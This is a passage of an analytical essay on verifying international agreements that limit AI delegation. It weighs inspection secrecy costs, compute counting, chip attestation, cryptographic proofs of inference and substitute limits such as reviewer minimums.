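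Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. To find hidden weapons, UN inspectors had to go wherever weapons might be, including sites used by the services that guarded Saddam Hussein. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services, so Iraq would have had a reason to keep inspectors out even if it had no weapons left to hide.

As inspectors see more, the watching state is more likely to detect a breach, but the access does more harm to the watched state. The watching state insists on some minimum chance of detection, and the watched state accepts harm only up to some maximum. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states will not reach an agreement, even if both would gain from the limit on delegation.

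Suppose two rival countries agree that officers, not software, will choose between military plans. The table shows what inspectors could learn from an army's planning staff.

| What a foreign inspector sees | What it shows about delegation | What else it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules on who approves plans | Formal authority only | Little |
| The number of plans and the minutes spent on each | Approvals too fast to be real | A rush of planning before an attack |
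| The software's proposals and the officers' changes | How often officers depart from the software | The plans |
| A seeded-error test | Whether officers catch bad proposals | Which mistakes an enemy could count on them to miss |
| A week without the software | Whether the staff can still plan | How much a cyberattack would hurt |

The most informative tests of human judgement are also the ones that would help an enemy most. No general would let a rival run the last two tests, and a rival that settled for the first would learn only what it could read in a manual.

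A civilian ministry has more options than the army. A benefits agency's files are private, but a foreign power gains little military advantage from knowing how an official weighed a claim for housing support. A trade ministry's records are closer to the army's in sensitivity, because they would show what it is prepared to concede in the next negotiation. Foreign inspection is therefore most feasible in bodies like the benefits agency, which a rival has the least reason to inspect.

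Delaying inspections could ease the secrecy problem. Each military staff could file a daily cryptographic fingerprint of its decision records with a neutral body, then open a random sample of those records for inspection two years later, when most of the plans are out of date. But a state would learn of a breach two years late, and old plans still reveal how an army makes decisions.

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) extends the argument to technology with both civilian and military uses. They expect agreements to depend on how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into everything else a state does. Both factors make it harder to agree on limits to AI delegation. Inspectors need a close look to distinguish software that advises from software that decides, and when a whole ministry uses the software, inspecting it that closely exposes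 much of the ministry.

### What the machines can prove

Researchers who study AI treaties have mostly proposed inspecting computers, which reveals less than reading a staff's plans. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, analysed several possible agreements under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They concluded that states could verify many of the agreements without speculative inventions, though some would need years of development first. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks for AI that runs on thousands of advanced chips. One layer is built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against a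 determined cheat.

These proposals concern how states build and run large AI systems. A UN advisory brief, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, similarly defines AI verification as independent confirmation of how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. This definition does not cover who acts on the system's output.

**Counting computing power.** The number of operations a data centre performs is roughly

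*N* × *r* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *r* the operations each can do per second, *u* the share of that capacity in use and *t* the time in seconds. With 10,000 chips that each manage 10¹⁵ operations a second, 40% use and 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵. That is enough to train a large model. Inspectors can check parts of the sum from outside, because so many chips need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity, and Baker and colleagues discuss sensors that would estimate the work from physical signals such as power use.

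Deciding a case with AI takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a model. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each word or word fragment it reads. Marta's 200-page file contains about 80,000 words and fragments, so reading it takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 40 seconds on one of the chips above. At that rate, a single chip could process all 12,000 of the benefits agency's monthly refusals in under six days, even if every file were as long as Marta's. An inspector who measured computing power accurately enough to catch a secret training run would still miss this use of AI.

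Hardware attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer installs in some AI chips. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded on it and signs it with the key, and an inspector can check the signature without seeing the software. This proves that a particular chip ran a particular program, provided nobody has extracted the key. The inspector must also trust the manufacturer, and a Chinese ministry may not trust an American company, or the reverse. The separate devices that Baker and colleagues describe would reduce the need for this trust, as would rerunning a random sample of the work on a machine that both sides trust.

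Attestation covers only the chips enrolled in it. An agency could attest to every use of its declared model and still run an undeclared one on an ordinary computer.

A cryptographic proof can replace trust in the chip. The agency first publishes a fingerprint that commits it to one model without revealing the model. With each output, it then supplies a proof that this model produced the output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof. If the agency swapped in a stricter model for one group of claimants, it could not produce valid proofs for those claims.

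Existing systems for full proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir, 2026). At 300 seconds each, proofs for 12,000 refusals a month would take 1,000 hours of machine time, and larger models would take longer. Two machines could manage 1,000 hours a month, so the computing time is tolerable for a short list of reserved decisions, though not for everything staff ask a chatbot.

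Jois and colleagues propose a lighter method that checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation. Even if each check had only a 10% chance of exposing a substituted model, 50 independent checks would have a 99.5% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

Suppose all three methods work perfectly on one refused claim. A treaty body knows how many operations the agency's computer performed, has the chip's signature for the declared model, and holds a proof that this model recommended refusal. The official may have spent 20 minutes on the file before agreeing, or signed the refusal at once. The evidence is the same in both cases because it covers only what happened before she saw the recommendation.

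The methods would still help an inspector check decision records, because an agency could not later replace a bad proposal with a better one or claim that its software had left the choice open. But the methods cannot show that an official consulted no other model, since a proof about one output does not cover an output that nobody declared.

Staff could report what the machines miss. A claims reviewer or a staff officer knows whether her colleagues read what they sign, and the whistleblower programmes in the outer layers of Baker and colleagues' verification scheme would let her report it if they don't. A reviewer who reports a breach to her own country's inspectorate has some legal protection, but an officer who reports one to a foreign inspectorate may be tried for treason.

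### Limits that are easier to see

States have dealt with this verification problem before by limiting something they could see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could not count each other's warheads, but their satellites could count missile silos, so they froze the number of launchers. The limit held, but both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile, so the number of warheads, which was what mattered, kept rising.

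A substitute for a limit on AI delegation should be judged by how well a foreign state can detect a breach and how closely the substitute serves the original limit's aim.

| Limit | Visibility from abroad | Closeness to the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | Good for large data centres, poor for scattered chips | Loose, since one chip can settle thousands of cases |
| Ban on training more capable models | Fair, if attestation works | Loose, since existing models can already recommend decisions |
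| Ban on AI in a named decision | Poor inside an office or command post | Close, but only for that decision |
| A final step that only a person can carry out, such as turning a key | Good, if inspectors may examine the equipment | Rules out full automation but not rubber-stamping |
| A minimum number of human reviewers | Fair, from headcounts and payrolls | Moderate, since reviewers may not review |

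A cap on computing power would become less effective at limiting delegation over time, much as the freeze on launchers became less effective at its purpose. Better software gets more out of the same chips, so states could keep to the cap while delegating more each year. The cap could still slow the improvement of AI systems, and so slow the growth of the advantage that firms and armies get from relying on them. That would relieve some of the pressure to delegate, but it wouldn't control whether any particular decision is delegated.

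Bans on specific uses match the aim of limiting delegation most closely, and a few of them may need little verification. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no inspections. Neither country wants its own software to start a nuclear war, so each has a reason to keep the promise whatever the other does. Rivals need to check each other's compliance only where restraint could put them at a disadvantage. A ban on software that picks targets in battle would need such checks, because an army that waits for an officer to decide may lose to one that doesn't.

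A minimum number of reviewers is a less familiar treaty limit, but checking it would be the closest equivalent to visiting a mill at night. If the rule required 20 minutes of a paid official's time for each refusal, the benefits agency would need 4,000 hours a month for its 12,000 refusals, or 29 reviewers working 140 hours each. A foreign inspector could count the reviewers and check the payroll without opening a claimant's file. She could not tell whether they were thinking about each case, but the agency would have to pay them anyway, so it would save much less by letting software decide. The rule would therefore lower *g*, the gain from a breach, whereas the other checks are meant to raise the chance of catching one. It would do little to limit delegation in an army, which delegates to gain speed and would willingly pay 29 officers to sign off on the software's decisions.
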